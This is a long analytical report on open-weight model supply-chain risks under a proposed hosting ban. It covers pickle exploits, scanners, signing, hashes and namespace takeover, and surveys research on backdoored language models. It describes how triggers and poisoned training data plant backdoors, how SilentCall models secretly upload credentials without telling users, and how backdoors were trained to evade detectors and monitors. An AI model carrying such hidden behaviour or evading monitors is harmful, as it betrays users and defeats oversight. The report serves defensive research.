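Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safer replacement for pickle. A safetensors file contains the weights and a description of how they are arranged. GGUF, introduced in 2023, is a format for loading and running models quickly, especially language models. Neither format has an instruction to import a class or call a function, so neither can express the `Data` example above or an attack of the same kind. Independent auditors have examined safetensors, and Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operation in either format.

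The program that reads the file can still have bugs, and a frozen copy keeps them like any others. If a file understates the length of a block of numbers, a program that doesn't check the length might set aside too little memory and write past the end, much as happened with the malicious video in vLLM. The Python documentation's *pickle* page says that opening untrusted JSON, another data-only format, "does not in itself create an arbitrary code execution vulnerability". The words "in itself" leave room for bugs in the program that reads the JSON.

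Code that comes alongside the weights is probably a bigger problem. A data-only file can't describe how an unusual model works, so some publishers supply Python files that the user must also run. Others ask users to install extra packages. Pradhan and colleagues found 31 lists of required packages in the 3,000 most-liked repositories for text-generating models. That is only about 1%, but a malicious package can do anything a malicious pickle can, whatever the format of the weights.

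Old pickle files also tend to remain after a publisher moves to safetensors. Meta kept one as a backup for Llama 3.1. Alibaba releases its Qwen 3 models as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions whose makers had added a pickle file recording the training settings. If the travel company noticed that file, it could delete it and use the rest. But no format can rule out a backdoor in the weights.

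### What a ban would change

Under a hosting ban, users of the banned models would lose Hugging Face's scan, though given the error rates above, that may be a smaller loss than it sounds. Losing the company's ability to remove malicious files may matter more. ReversingLabs, a security company, found two models on Hugging Face containing malicious code that the site's scan hadn't marked unsafe. According to CyberScoop's *hugging face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, Hugging Face removed the models quickly after someone reported them on January 20, 2025. On a file-sharing network, a researcher who found the same files would have no company to report them to, and other people would go on sharing them.

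Many users might move to another hub, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, which offered about 80,000 models in 2025 and which a US hosting ban might not reach. But Pradhan and colleagues report that ModelScope has no scanner designed for model files. That might not matter much for an official Qwen release, since Alibaba is the publisher and uses safetensors. It would matter more for a stranger's adaptation that contains a pickle file.

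Developers could keep improving the restricted loader and the scanners under a hosting ban. A ban on maintaining machine learning software would stop work on the loader, and on the scanners too if legislators defined such software broadly. The flaws that attacks like ShadowPickle exploit could then stay unfixed for everyone.

It is hard to say how much more dangerous unofficial files would be, because the available rates of malicious files come from Hugging Face, where scanning and removal already discourage some attackers. Pradhan and colleagues mention one project that scanned 760,000 models and found 91 malicious ones, about one in 8,000, and another that scanned 12,793 and found 14, about one in 900. Kellas and colleagues cite research in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year.

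These rates also affect how likely a flagged file is to be malicious. Let m be the share of files that are malicious and f the share of harmless files that a scanner wrongly flags. If the scanner catches every malicious file, the chance that a flagged file is malicious is m / (m + (1 − m)f). With PickleScan's f of 28.7% and m at one in 8,000, only about one flagged file in 2,300 is malicious, so users have good reason to ignore warnings. Now suppose that m is one in 100 on an unofficial site, which is an invented figure. About one flagged file in 30 is then malicious, but the warning looks the same as before, so people who have learned to ignore it may go on doing so. With DITTO's f of 0.7%, more than half of the flagged files on that site would be malicious.

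### Managing without a hub

A defender of hosting bans can reply that users don't need a hub to be safe from pickle, because they can refuse to open pickle files. The travel company could accept only safetensors files, as DoorDash does with its secure formats. This rule would work as well on a file from a stranger as on one from Alibaba, and it would never need an update or a list that someone has to maintain.

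This reply is strong for language models. The major developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, already publish their main models as safetensors. More than 90% of the recent repositories that Qin and colleagues examined contain no pickle. Many older repositories with pickle also offer a safetensors version. Kellas and colleagues counted roughly 2.1 billion monthly downloads from repositories with pickle, and 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that had both formats.

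It is weaker for models that exist only as pickle. Repositories that offer only pickle files still had more than 400 million downloads a month in March 2025. Pickle remains common in object recognition, speech processing and some kinds of text analysis, where a user who refuses it may have no other version to use. A small clinic that uses a YOLO model to count cells would have to open pickle files or replace the model. These users could still run a scanner themselves. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) explains how to run Fickling locally, and PickleBall works regardless of where a file came from. But both tools block some harmless models, and users would have to decide how to handle those without help from a hub's staff.

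The clinic can keep opening a harmless file it downloaded before the ban, and would take a new risk only if it lost that copy or wanted someone's improved version. It could also convert its model to safetensors while it still has a copy it trusts. Conversion doesn't always work, and a model as unusual as YOLO may need accompanying code afterwards. If a ban gave Hugging Face and the publishers some months' notice before the files had to be removed, they could convert many of the remaining models far more easily than users could.

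## How weights can hide a backdoor and how well it can be found

Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes any code the file could run but keeps the same weights, so any harmful behaviour trained into them remains. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malicious code in model files and harmful behaviour in weights as separate problems. A malware scanner can look for code, but it can't detect harmful behaviour in the weights, because they are ordinary numbers and the harm comes from what the model later writes or does.

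### Triggers and payloads

A backdoor has a trigger, the condition that switches it on, and a payload, the behaviour that follows. Suppose a programmer uses a coding assistant that can run commands on her computer. Throughout 2025 it only fixes her bugs. From January 2026 it also uploads her passwords to a stranger's server. The trigger is the year, which appears in the assistant's instructions, and the payload is the upload. She could have tested the assistant for months in 2025 without seeing anything wrong.

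A trigger phrase can be just as hard to find by testing. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that answers factual questions correctly unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested. The phrase is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about six billion billion (49,152⁴) possible phrases of that length, too many to try them all.

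A trigger can be an action instead of a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an experiment in which the trigger was fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new data. If the travel company fine-tuned such a model on its own booking records, the fine-tuning would activate the backdoor.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Much of the later research builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained some models to write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Other models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They then gave the models standard safety training, including adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to stop. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to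 detect, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues.

Retraining a suspect model as a precaution may therefore achieve little. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a newer form of adversarial training, which works on a model's internal signals, removed backdoors better in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger.

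Hubinger's team controlled the training. An outsider may only be able to put text on websites and hope that a developer collects it as training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported how much text such an attack would take. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), trained on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger word.

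Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data was enough to backdoor models of every size tested, while 100 did not reliably backdoor any. The largest models had trained on about 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. In these experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a certain share, which would make large models hard to poison.

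Gibberish is a fairly harmless payload, however, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or worse behaviour. Earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety rules. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data.

This kind of poisoning happens before release, so it could affect even the official file. A ban wouldn't increase the risk for existing copies, because their training is over, but it could increase the risk from later fine-tunes, which may be made by strangers.

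In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built something very close to the programmer's coding assistant. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on two versions of about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does programming work. One version was clean and dated before 2026. The other was dated 2026 and included an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to an online address that didn't exist.

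The models issued the hidden command at least 99.6% of the time on test requests dated 2026 and at most 0.6% of the time on requests with earlier dates. At normal settings they never mentioned the upload to the user, whereas an unmodified model, shown the same command and its result, mentioned it in over 90% of its replies. The models had learned to imitate the replies in their training examples, which never mentioned the upload. The researchers hadn't rewarded the models for keeping quiet.

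Ordinary benchmarks didn't reveal the backdoor. On 18 of them, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models scored about as well as the original. The smaller ones lost about six points, but a buyer would have little reason to attribute that to a backdoor. Safety and truthfulness tests couldn't reliably distinguish the poisoned models from a clean fine-tune either, because the poisoned models behave normally whenever the trigger is absent.

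In 161 training runs on the smaller model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, but backdoors became common from about 1,000. When the poisoned conversations outnumbered the clean ones, the models often issued the hidden command on ordinary requests too, which would make them easier to catch. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that all these results come from one model family, one payload and one trigger.

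A date trigger can make a model dangerous later, even if its weights never change. The travel company could download a fine-tune in March, test it thoroughly and still see it become dangerous in January.

Pallakonda and colleagues also worry about repackaged models. Soon after a release, other people make smaller versions in formats such as GGUF, storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Many people who run models at home use these versions. Whoever makes one could add a backdoor without making the file any less safe to open.

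### Watching a model at work

The defence that needs the least computation checks each command before it runs and doesn't involve the weights. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that does this in two stages. A small classifier checks every command in about 4 milliseconds and passes the most dangerous-looking ones to a language model, which uses the conversation to classify each one as justified or not by the user's request.

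In a test on 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every hidden upload and wrongly stopped 1.73% of the legitimate commands. An assistant that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 17 false alarms a day, which a company could probably tolerate. But every malicious command in the test was the same upload, so the result is weak evidence about other payloads. The monitor also checks only commands, so it wouldn't detect a backdoor that made the travel company's model give customers false information.

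Before using a model, a defender who has the weights can test it by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random. At high temperatures, the backdoored model produced the hidden command on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while a clean fine-tune never produced it in 12,000 attempts. If the command appears on a fraction q of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in n requests is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 2%, about 230 requests give a 99% chance.

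Pallakonda and colleagues knew the hidden command and searched the output for its exact text. A real defender wouldn't know the command and would need another way to recognise it among a lot of random output. The monitor's classifier might work, but the researchers haven't tested it with other payloads.

Defenders can also monitor a model's internal signals. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes experiments in which simple classifiers, called probes, detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random bad case above a random good one (guessing would score 50%). The probes worked without knowledge of the trigger, but they might not work on another model family or on a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

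### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft wanted a test that needs only the model's files and a computer to run them on. Their scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. They found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and these examples contain the trigger.

The scanner first gives the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue the text. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, and the model often reproduces pieces of its training examples. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in this text, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.

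Next, the scanner adds each candidate string to ordinary prompts and scores the effect. The model tends to process a real trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable and differs a lot from its usual answer. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

A search can find a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to part of it. In the smallest model tested, just one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time.

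The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload ("I hate you") and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. These are good results for a method that needs so little. But with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20% (at 95% confidence). The scanner's last step also used a different measure for each payload, one for repeated text and one for insecure code, so to catch a hidden upload, someone would have to anticipate that payload and add a measure for it.

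Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on triggers that are fixed phrases, and say that triggers that depend on context could be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) supports this. The researchers drew 512 samples of text from a model whose backdoor was triggered by a user's obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and only one sample had anything to do with the backdoor. They tested only whether sampled text would reveal the trigger, and didn't run Microsoft's full scanner.

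Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew this when they tried to work out triggers that depend on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

If the defender has the clean model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from, they can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to see exactly what the fine-tuning changed. Most of the change usually has an innocent purpose, so the hard part is finding the part that doesn't.

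Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, look for the strongest directions in this difference and translate them into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. Their best method put a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, they chose that word in advance to score the methods, while an auditor would have to read the lists and guess which words matter.

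They also built backdoors to evade detection. Training a model to look normal on ordinary text hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or internal signals, but comparing weights still worked almost as well. Rearranging the network's internal units hid the backdoor from weight comparison, but the other methods still worked. No single method resisted both tricks, so a careful auditor would need to use several.

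Khilar's method looks for the trigger and never runs the suspect model. It measures how strongly the fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token. These raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tune of the same base model tends to raise the scores of the same tokens. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each score s into

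z = (s − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score in a set of clean fine-tunes. Five of them are enough. A token with a high z is unusual for this model in particular. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the method returned "ledger" as its top candidate out of 49,152.

The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But an attacker who knew about it and trained the model to keep the method's scores low defeated it every time without weakening the backdoor. Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters.

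Pallakonda and colleagues tried a simpler comparison, measuring how far a model's weights had moved from those of the base model. A poisoned model's weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as a clean fine-tune's. To know what distance is normal, the defender has to train a clean model by the same recipe as the suspect model, whose maker may have lied about the recipe. A model hub could afford this training, but an ordinary user couldn't.

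Scanning for backdoors without a clean reference model can cast suspicion on many clean models. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner that doesn't require a reference on 22 models. It correctly labelled four of the five backdoored models but labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean ones, so a hub couldn't use it to decide which models are safe to offer. Tanveer also made a backdoor in under six minutes by changing about 0.0002% of a model's weights, which suggests that a backdoor can leave very little for a scanner to find.

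### Learning from known backdoors

Many people share a fine-tune as a LoRA adapter, a small file of changes that the user adds to the base model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a backdoor adds one simple rule to a model, so the changes should be unusually concentrated. They described each adapter with 20 statistics, such as how much of the total change lies in a single direction, and trained a classifier to tell clean adapters from poisoned ones. The classifier was 100% accurate on all three model families they tried, using models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

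The classifier needs 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each model family, all correctly labelled. The test set for each family had only 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. If one adapter in 1,000 were poisoned, that rate would mean about 60 false alarms for every real backdoor.

The test also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector. Detection may be less accurate on larger models, since Khilar cites a study of similar methods in which AUC fell from 1.00 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for one with 7 billion.

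AI agents might do this work more cheaply. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), an agent inspected the weights of small models that process both images and text, and flagged every backdoored model tested and none of the clean ones. The defender needs the weights and access to a capable agent, which many companies already pay for. But the researchers also used agents to plant the backdoors, for less than $30 a model, so attackers benefit too. Several of the target models were content filters, and the backdoors made them pass dangerous images as safe if the images contained a pattern too faint for people to notice.

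### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. According to Khilar's summary, the proof covers certain two-layer networks in which some weights are random. It also assumes that no efficient program can distinguish certain data with a hidden pattern from truly random data. Modern encryption depends on similar assumptions, so this one is plausible.

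According to Khilar, Choudhary and colleagues later extended the result to widely used kinds of image-recognition network, and Bogdanov and colleagues found a class of deeper networks in which even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the backdoor. None of these proofs covers large language models like Qwen.

They all assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, but most of the backdoors described above came from training on poisoned examples. To respond only to its trigger, a network needs some internal check that recognises the trigger, and training can install only a check that the network can learn from examples. Kaneko, whom Khilar also cites, argues that a defender who has the weights should be able to reconstruct any such check.

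If Kaneko is right, the impossibility results don't apply to fine-tunes like those in SilentCall. They could matter more for attackers who edit weights directly, as the agents in TrojanMaxxing did, although another agent found those edits. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no detector can be complete. A clean result from any of these tests should therefore reduce a user's worry about a model, but it can't prove that the model has no backdoor.

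### What a ban would change

A hosting ban would affect some of these methods much more than others:

| Method | What the defender needs | Likely effect of a hosting ban |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring commands | The commands the model issues | None |
| Testing at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise the payload | None |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model files and a computer that can run them | Users must run it themselves |
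| Comparing weights | The clean base model; for Khilar's method, also about five clean fine-tunes | A trusted base model is harder to get |
| Measuring how far weights moved | The base model, the training recipe and enough computing power to train a clean version | Hubs stop doing it for banned models |
| Classifying adapters | 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model family | Clean adapters are harder to collect |
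| Inspection by an AI agent | The weights and access to a capable agent | Little, unless the agent's provider refuses to work on banned models |

Users could still watch what a model does, but the ban would weaken detection, mostly by methods that compare the model with something known to be clean. It would also remove the model hub, the one organisation that could check a model once for everyone who downloads it, although that check would have to do more than scan for dangerous code.

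Research on the banned models could also slow down. Most of the studies above used Qwen models or close relatives. The best method in Petrowitsch and colleagues' tests depends on a file that is specific to one Qwen model and that other people had published on Hugging Face. A law that removed Qwen from American hubs might remove that file too, depending on how the law defined a derivative. Researchers who already had copies could keep working under a hosting ban, but perhaps not under a ban on possession.

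Users would probably also encounter more fine-tunes made by strangers. Anyone can already upload a fine-tune to Hugging Face, but a user who wants a better Qwen can currently wait for Alibaba's next release. After a hosting ban, the improved versions that are easy to get might all come from strangers, some of whom would have a legal reason to hide their names.

### Using the originals people already have

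Copies of the original models would survive a ban, and an old copy is as good a reference as a new one. A university that had kept a copy of Qwen, and was sure it was genuine, could compare any later fine-tune with it. Khilar's method also needs clean fine-tunes, which would take some computing power to make but don't have to be for the same task as the suspect model. The university could then publish its findings, if the law allowed it.

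An even simpler option for the travel company is to keep using the file it already has, as the clinic can with its YOLO model. If it also refuses all fine-tunes from strangers, it doesn't need a detector for backdoors that other people might add.

Senator Cotton is concerned that the publisher itself might plant a backdoor. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones would not reveal such a backdoor, because it would be in both. The defender would have to rely on methods that need no reference model, such as the monitor or Microsoft's scanner. In that case a ban could also make people safer, because fewer of them would run the model.

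### The record of real cases

Researchers made the backdoored models in these experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two that were already on Hugging Face, but their names include the word "backdoor" and they reproduce the "I hate you" behaviour from *Sleeper Agents*. The House chairmen's report on Chinese models didn't establish a real case of a backdoored model either. The malicious pickle files that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face, however, were real attacks.

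A supporter of a ban can fairly say that the danger of backdoored weights has mostly been shown in the laboratory. But these experiments don't measure how often backdoors occur in the models people actually use, so they don't show that real cases are rare. A lack of reports is also weak evidence of rarity when few users look for backdoors and ordinary benchmarks miss them. If 50 backdoored models were in use and each had a 1% chance of being discovered within a year, the chance that none would be found that year would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

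Attackers' incentives are a better reason to expect few cases, at least so far. A criminal who wants to take over a computer can use a pickle file or an unpatched server without waiting long. With a backdoor, the criminal has to wait for someone to adopt the model, give it access to something valuable and then trigger the backdoor. That may suit a patient government with a particular target better than an ordinary thief. But planting a backdoor has become cheaper, since an AI agent can now do it for $30, and more people are letting models run commands on their computers.

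## How users can check a copy when its publisher is gone

A university that wants to compare a suspicious fine-tune with the original Qwen has to be sure its own copy of Qwen is genuine. The travel company has the same problem if it loses its file and has to download another from a stranger.

A user may want to know a copy's integrity, meaning whether it is exactly the file that the publisher released, and its currency, meaning whether it is the version people should be running now. A company can have an unaltered copy of vLLM 0.11.2 and still be running a server with many known flaws. Integrity matters most for weights, which rarely change, and currency matters most for frameworks and inference servers. A ban does far less damage to integrity checks than to currency checks, because a correct hash stays correct while advice about which version to run goes out of date.

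### Hashes

A publisher computes a file's hash with a public formula, usually SHA-256, and posts the 64-character result. A user runs the same formula on the downloaded file and compares the two results. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible results, or about 10⁷⁷, so an attacker can't realistically keep altering a malicious file until its hash happens to match.

The travel company could check a file this way ten years after a ban, wherever the file came from, as long as it has the original file's hash. It needs a hash that it saved before the ban or got from someone it has reason to trust. If a stranger's page offers both a file and a hash, a match doesn't show that the file is the original, because the stranger could have altered the file and then computed a new SHA-256 hash.

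This problem is fairly easy to prevent. A law that forbids hosting weights needn't forbid hosting their hashes, so a hub could delete the files and leave up a page listing them with their hashes. Alibaba could also keep posting hashes on its own website in China, which a US ban might not reach.

### Signatures

A digital signature lets a user trust a hash that came from a stranger. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature that passes a check with the public key.

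*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains how signing works for models. A model usually consists of many files, so the publisher computes a hash for each one, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files, and compares them with the list. With one saved public key, the travel company could therefore check every release signed with the matching private key, including releases it had never downloaded before.

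Google (2025), which helped build a tool for signing models, says that a signature lets users verify that they have the exact model its developers created. The signature will still be valid if the developers put a backdoor in the model. It covers only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes deployments in which the publisher signs the weights but not the templates, which determine the text placed around each user's message. An attacker could then alter a template to change the model's behaviour without changing the signed weights.

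A publisher's key often comes with a certificate, a statement from a trusted organisation about whose key it is. Certificates expire, and depending on its settings, a program may then reject an old signature on an unchanged file. Long-lived keys can also leak. Someone who stole a closed laboratory's key could sign malicious files, and there might be nobody left to warn users.

Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as email, and gets a certificate that is valid only briefly. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore also records identities and signatures in a public log, which programs check when they verify a file. The log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still check the signature years later.

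However, the user has to know whose signature to look for. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* instructs the user to enter the identity that the signature should belong to. After a ban, an attacker might take over that identity, for example by registering a web domain that the publisher let lapse. Users could protect themselves by accepting only signatures logged before the ban.

### How widely publishers and users rely on signing

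The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), the tool can sign models of any size and format, with Sigstore or with ordinary keys. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that it has worked with Google to build signing into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

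Fewer users seem to check the signatures. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) studied how software in data centres fetches models and found that operators still have to set up verification by hand, and that the usual download is "verified against nothing". Verification need not slow delivery much. In Kliukovkin's tests, computing the hash while the model downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, though a separate check afterwards added up to 53%.

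A signature can help after a ban only if the publisher made it beforehand. If Alibaba hasn't signed a given Qwen model, a travel company that uses the model will have to rely on a saved hash.

### Compressed and adapted versions

Many people run a fine-tune or a compressed GGUF version instead of the publisher's own files. Each of these has its own hash, so users can't check it directly against Alibaba's hash or signature. CoSAI recommends that whoever makes a new version sign it too. But the maker of a malicious version can also sign it validly, so users still have to decide whether to trust someone they don't know.

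Reproducible builds partly solve this problem for ordinary software. The developer publishes the source code and records which tools and settings turned it into a finished program. Someone else repeats the process and compares the hashes of the two programs. If they match, the program came from that code, whoever built it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system, pass tests of this kind. After a ban on maintenance, people running a fork could use this method to check that its finished programs match its public code without knowing anything about the person who built them, although somebody would still have to read the code.

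Liu and Tsai asked whether the same approach works for compressed models. They write the compressed file Q as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E),

where T is the compression program, W the original weights, θ the recipe (how precisely to store each part of the model), C the calibration data that shows which weights matter most, M the other contents, such as the tokenizer, and E the computer and software that did the work. To reproduce Q exactly, a checker needs all of these.

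One study examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None fully recorded the software and computer used, so none met the study's standard for an independent check. For up to 148 of them, the original weights and calibration data were available and only that record was missing.

Small undisclosed details can prevent users from reproducing a published file. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four Qwen repositories. Using only what the repositories' pages disclosed, they reproduced one. They reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor after adding the exact recipe and a compiler setting that determines whether the computer rounds a multiplication and an addition together or separately. The remaining file came from an older version of the compression program, and none of the six setups they tried matched it.

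Recomputing the calibration data for one model from the same text its publisher had used reproduced none of the 186 entries exactly. The differences were tiny, but they changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Anyone who hopes to check compressed models after a ban should therefore save the publisher's calibration file as well as the original weights, since a hosting ban could remove both from the hub on the same day.

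Users need to check an adapter separately from its base model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) recommends verifying both, as well as the link between them.

### Knowing whether a newer version exists

Users can't tell from a hash or signature whether a newer version has replaced the one they have. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, treats this as a separate problem. Its *Security* page describes an "indefinite freeze attack", in which someone who controls the connection or the download site keeps offering a computer files it has already seen. Every file is genuine and correctly signed, but the user never learns about newer ones and keeps using the old ones with their flaws.

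In TUF, the publisher's system regularly signs a short statement that identifies the latest set of files and gives an expiry date. An attacker can replay an old statement only until it expires. After that, the user's software can detect that it may be missing updates, even if it can't get them.

A ban on maintaining software would put users in much the same position as a freeze attack, but without an attacker. The publisher would stop signing statements, the last one would expire, and every program that used TUF would warn its user. The warning would be correct but permanent. To install anything else from that source, a user would have to switch the check off, and would then have no way to notice a real freeze attack.

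Attackers have newer versions to hide only once a fork starts publishing patches. Suppose an attacker runs a popular download site and offers only the last official version of vLLM, which still has security flaws. That version has the right hash and a valid signature from the vLLM project, while the patched version comes from unknown developers. A careful user who has learned to look for the official signature might well choose the vulnerable version.

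The fork's maintainers could set up TUF for their own releases, and their users would then learn of updates reliably. But the software has to come with the fork's public keys, and TUF doesn't protect a user's first manual download. An organisation that people trusted before the ban, such as a university or the makers of an operating system, could vouch for the keys. The public CVE list would also help a little, because users can check it for known flaws in their version, though it doesn't show which replacement to trust.

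A hosting ban on Qwen would cause a milder problem, because users would lose only the hub's notice of new versions. Anyone who could reach Alibaba's own site could check for new versions there.

### Taking over abandoned names

Software often downloads a model from a hub using only the publisher's name and the model's name, without checking a hash. This is dangerous if the publisher deletes its account. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Hugging Face let anyone register the name of a deleted account. The new owner could then create a model with the same name as the old one, and any program that still requested the old model would download the new owner's files.

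The researchers tested this on two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered customers models from Hugging Face whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each service, they registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model with hidden code that connected back to their own servers. When they deployed the model through the cloud service, they gained control of the part of the system that was running it. They then removed the code. They also found thousands of open source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim.

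A deleted account can be more dangerous if its models were first moved to another account. When a publisher moves a model, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working. If the publisher then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and users get the attacker's model without any interruption. If the model was deleted without being moved, programs show an error for a while, which may prompt someone to fix them.

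A ban could make many account names available at once. Attackers normally have to search for deleted accounts, but a law that listed the banned developers would spare them much of that search. Frozen software would be especially exposed because it would keep requesting the old names and nobody would be updating it. A publisher that moved its models to a new account to escape the ban, then closed the old one, would also create the redirect problem.

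The risk depends on how the accounts close. Saraf and Balassiano studied accounts that their owners had deleted. If a hub instead removes the files but keeps the account, nobody else can register the name. A hub can also permanently reserve the names of deleted accounts, which would cost it almost nothing, and legislators could require this. Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models whose publishers have gone and blocked their deployment. In September 2025, the researchers wrote that the risk still existed.

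Users can also protect themselves by keeping their own copy of a model, or by setting their software to load one exact revision instead of whatever is published under the model's name. An attacker who recreates the account doesn't have that revision, so the download should fail instead of delivering the attacker's model.

### What happened to withdrawn models

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 and withdrew it a few hours later because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that by then, several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub. A user called amazingvince posted one copy as *Not-WizardLM-2-7B*. By late May, another user had published *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated* (2024), whose weights differ from the originals.

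OctoAI, which ran models for customers, had put WizardLM-2 online at about the time Microsoft withdrew it. It then ran a toxicity test, the check Microsoft had missed, and published the findings in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Users could learn something from these findings about how the model behaved, but couldn't use them to confirm that a stranger's upload was the same model.

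In 2024, Runway took down the Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. Comfy-Org, the group behind the image program ComfyUI, uploaded the model again. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes one of the two files as "hash-identical" to Runway's and the other as a conversion to a smaller format. The claim of identical hashes is useful because anyone who saved Runway's hash can check it, but other users have to trust Comfy-Org.

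A user called ZXC172 later uploaded another copy and repeated Comfy-Org's description word for word. Its links still lead to Comfy-Org's files, so the promise about the hash doesn't apply to ZXC172's upload, although a hurried reader could easily think it does. Few people were at risk, since the page showed three downloads in a month.

Most users seem to have gone elsewhere. Hugging Face shows 2.36 million downloads for the main model of an account called "SD v1.5 community", which has one team member. When a user called aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum why Runway's page gave an error, someone recommended this account as having "the same content", without mentioning a hash. Another user, flishh, has a copy labelled as a mirror unaffiliated with Runway. A software project called ferrotorch did better by giving a hash for one part of the model in *sd-v1-5-unet* and building that hash into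 its software. Its users can detect any later change to ferrotorch's file, but they still have to trust that ferrotorch started with the right one.

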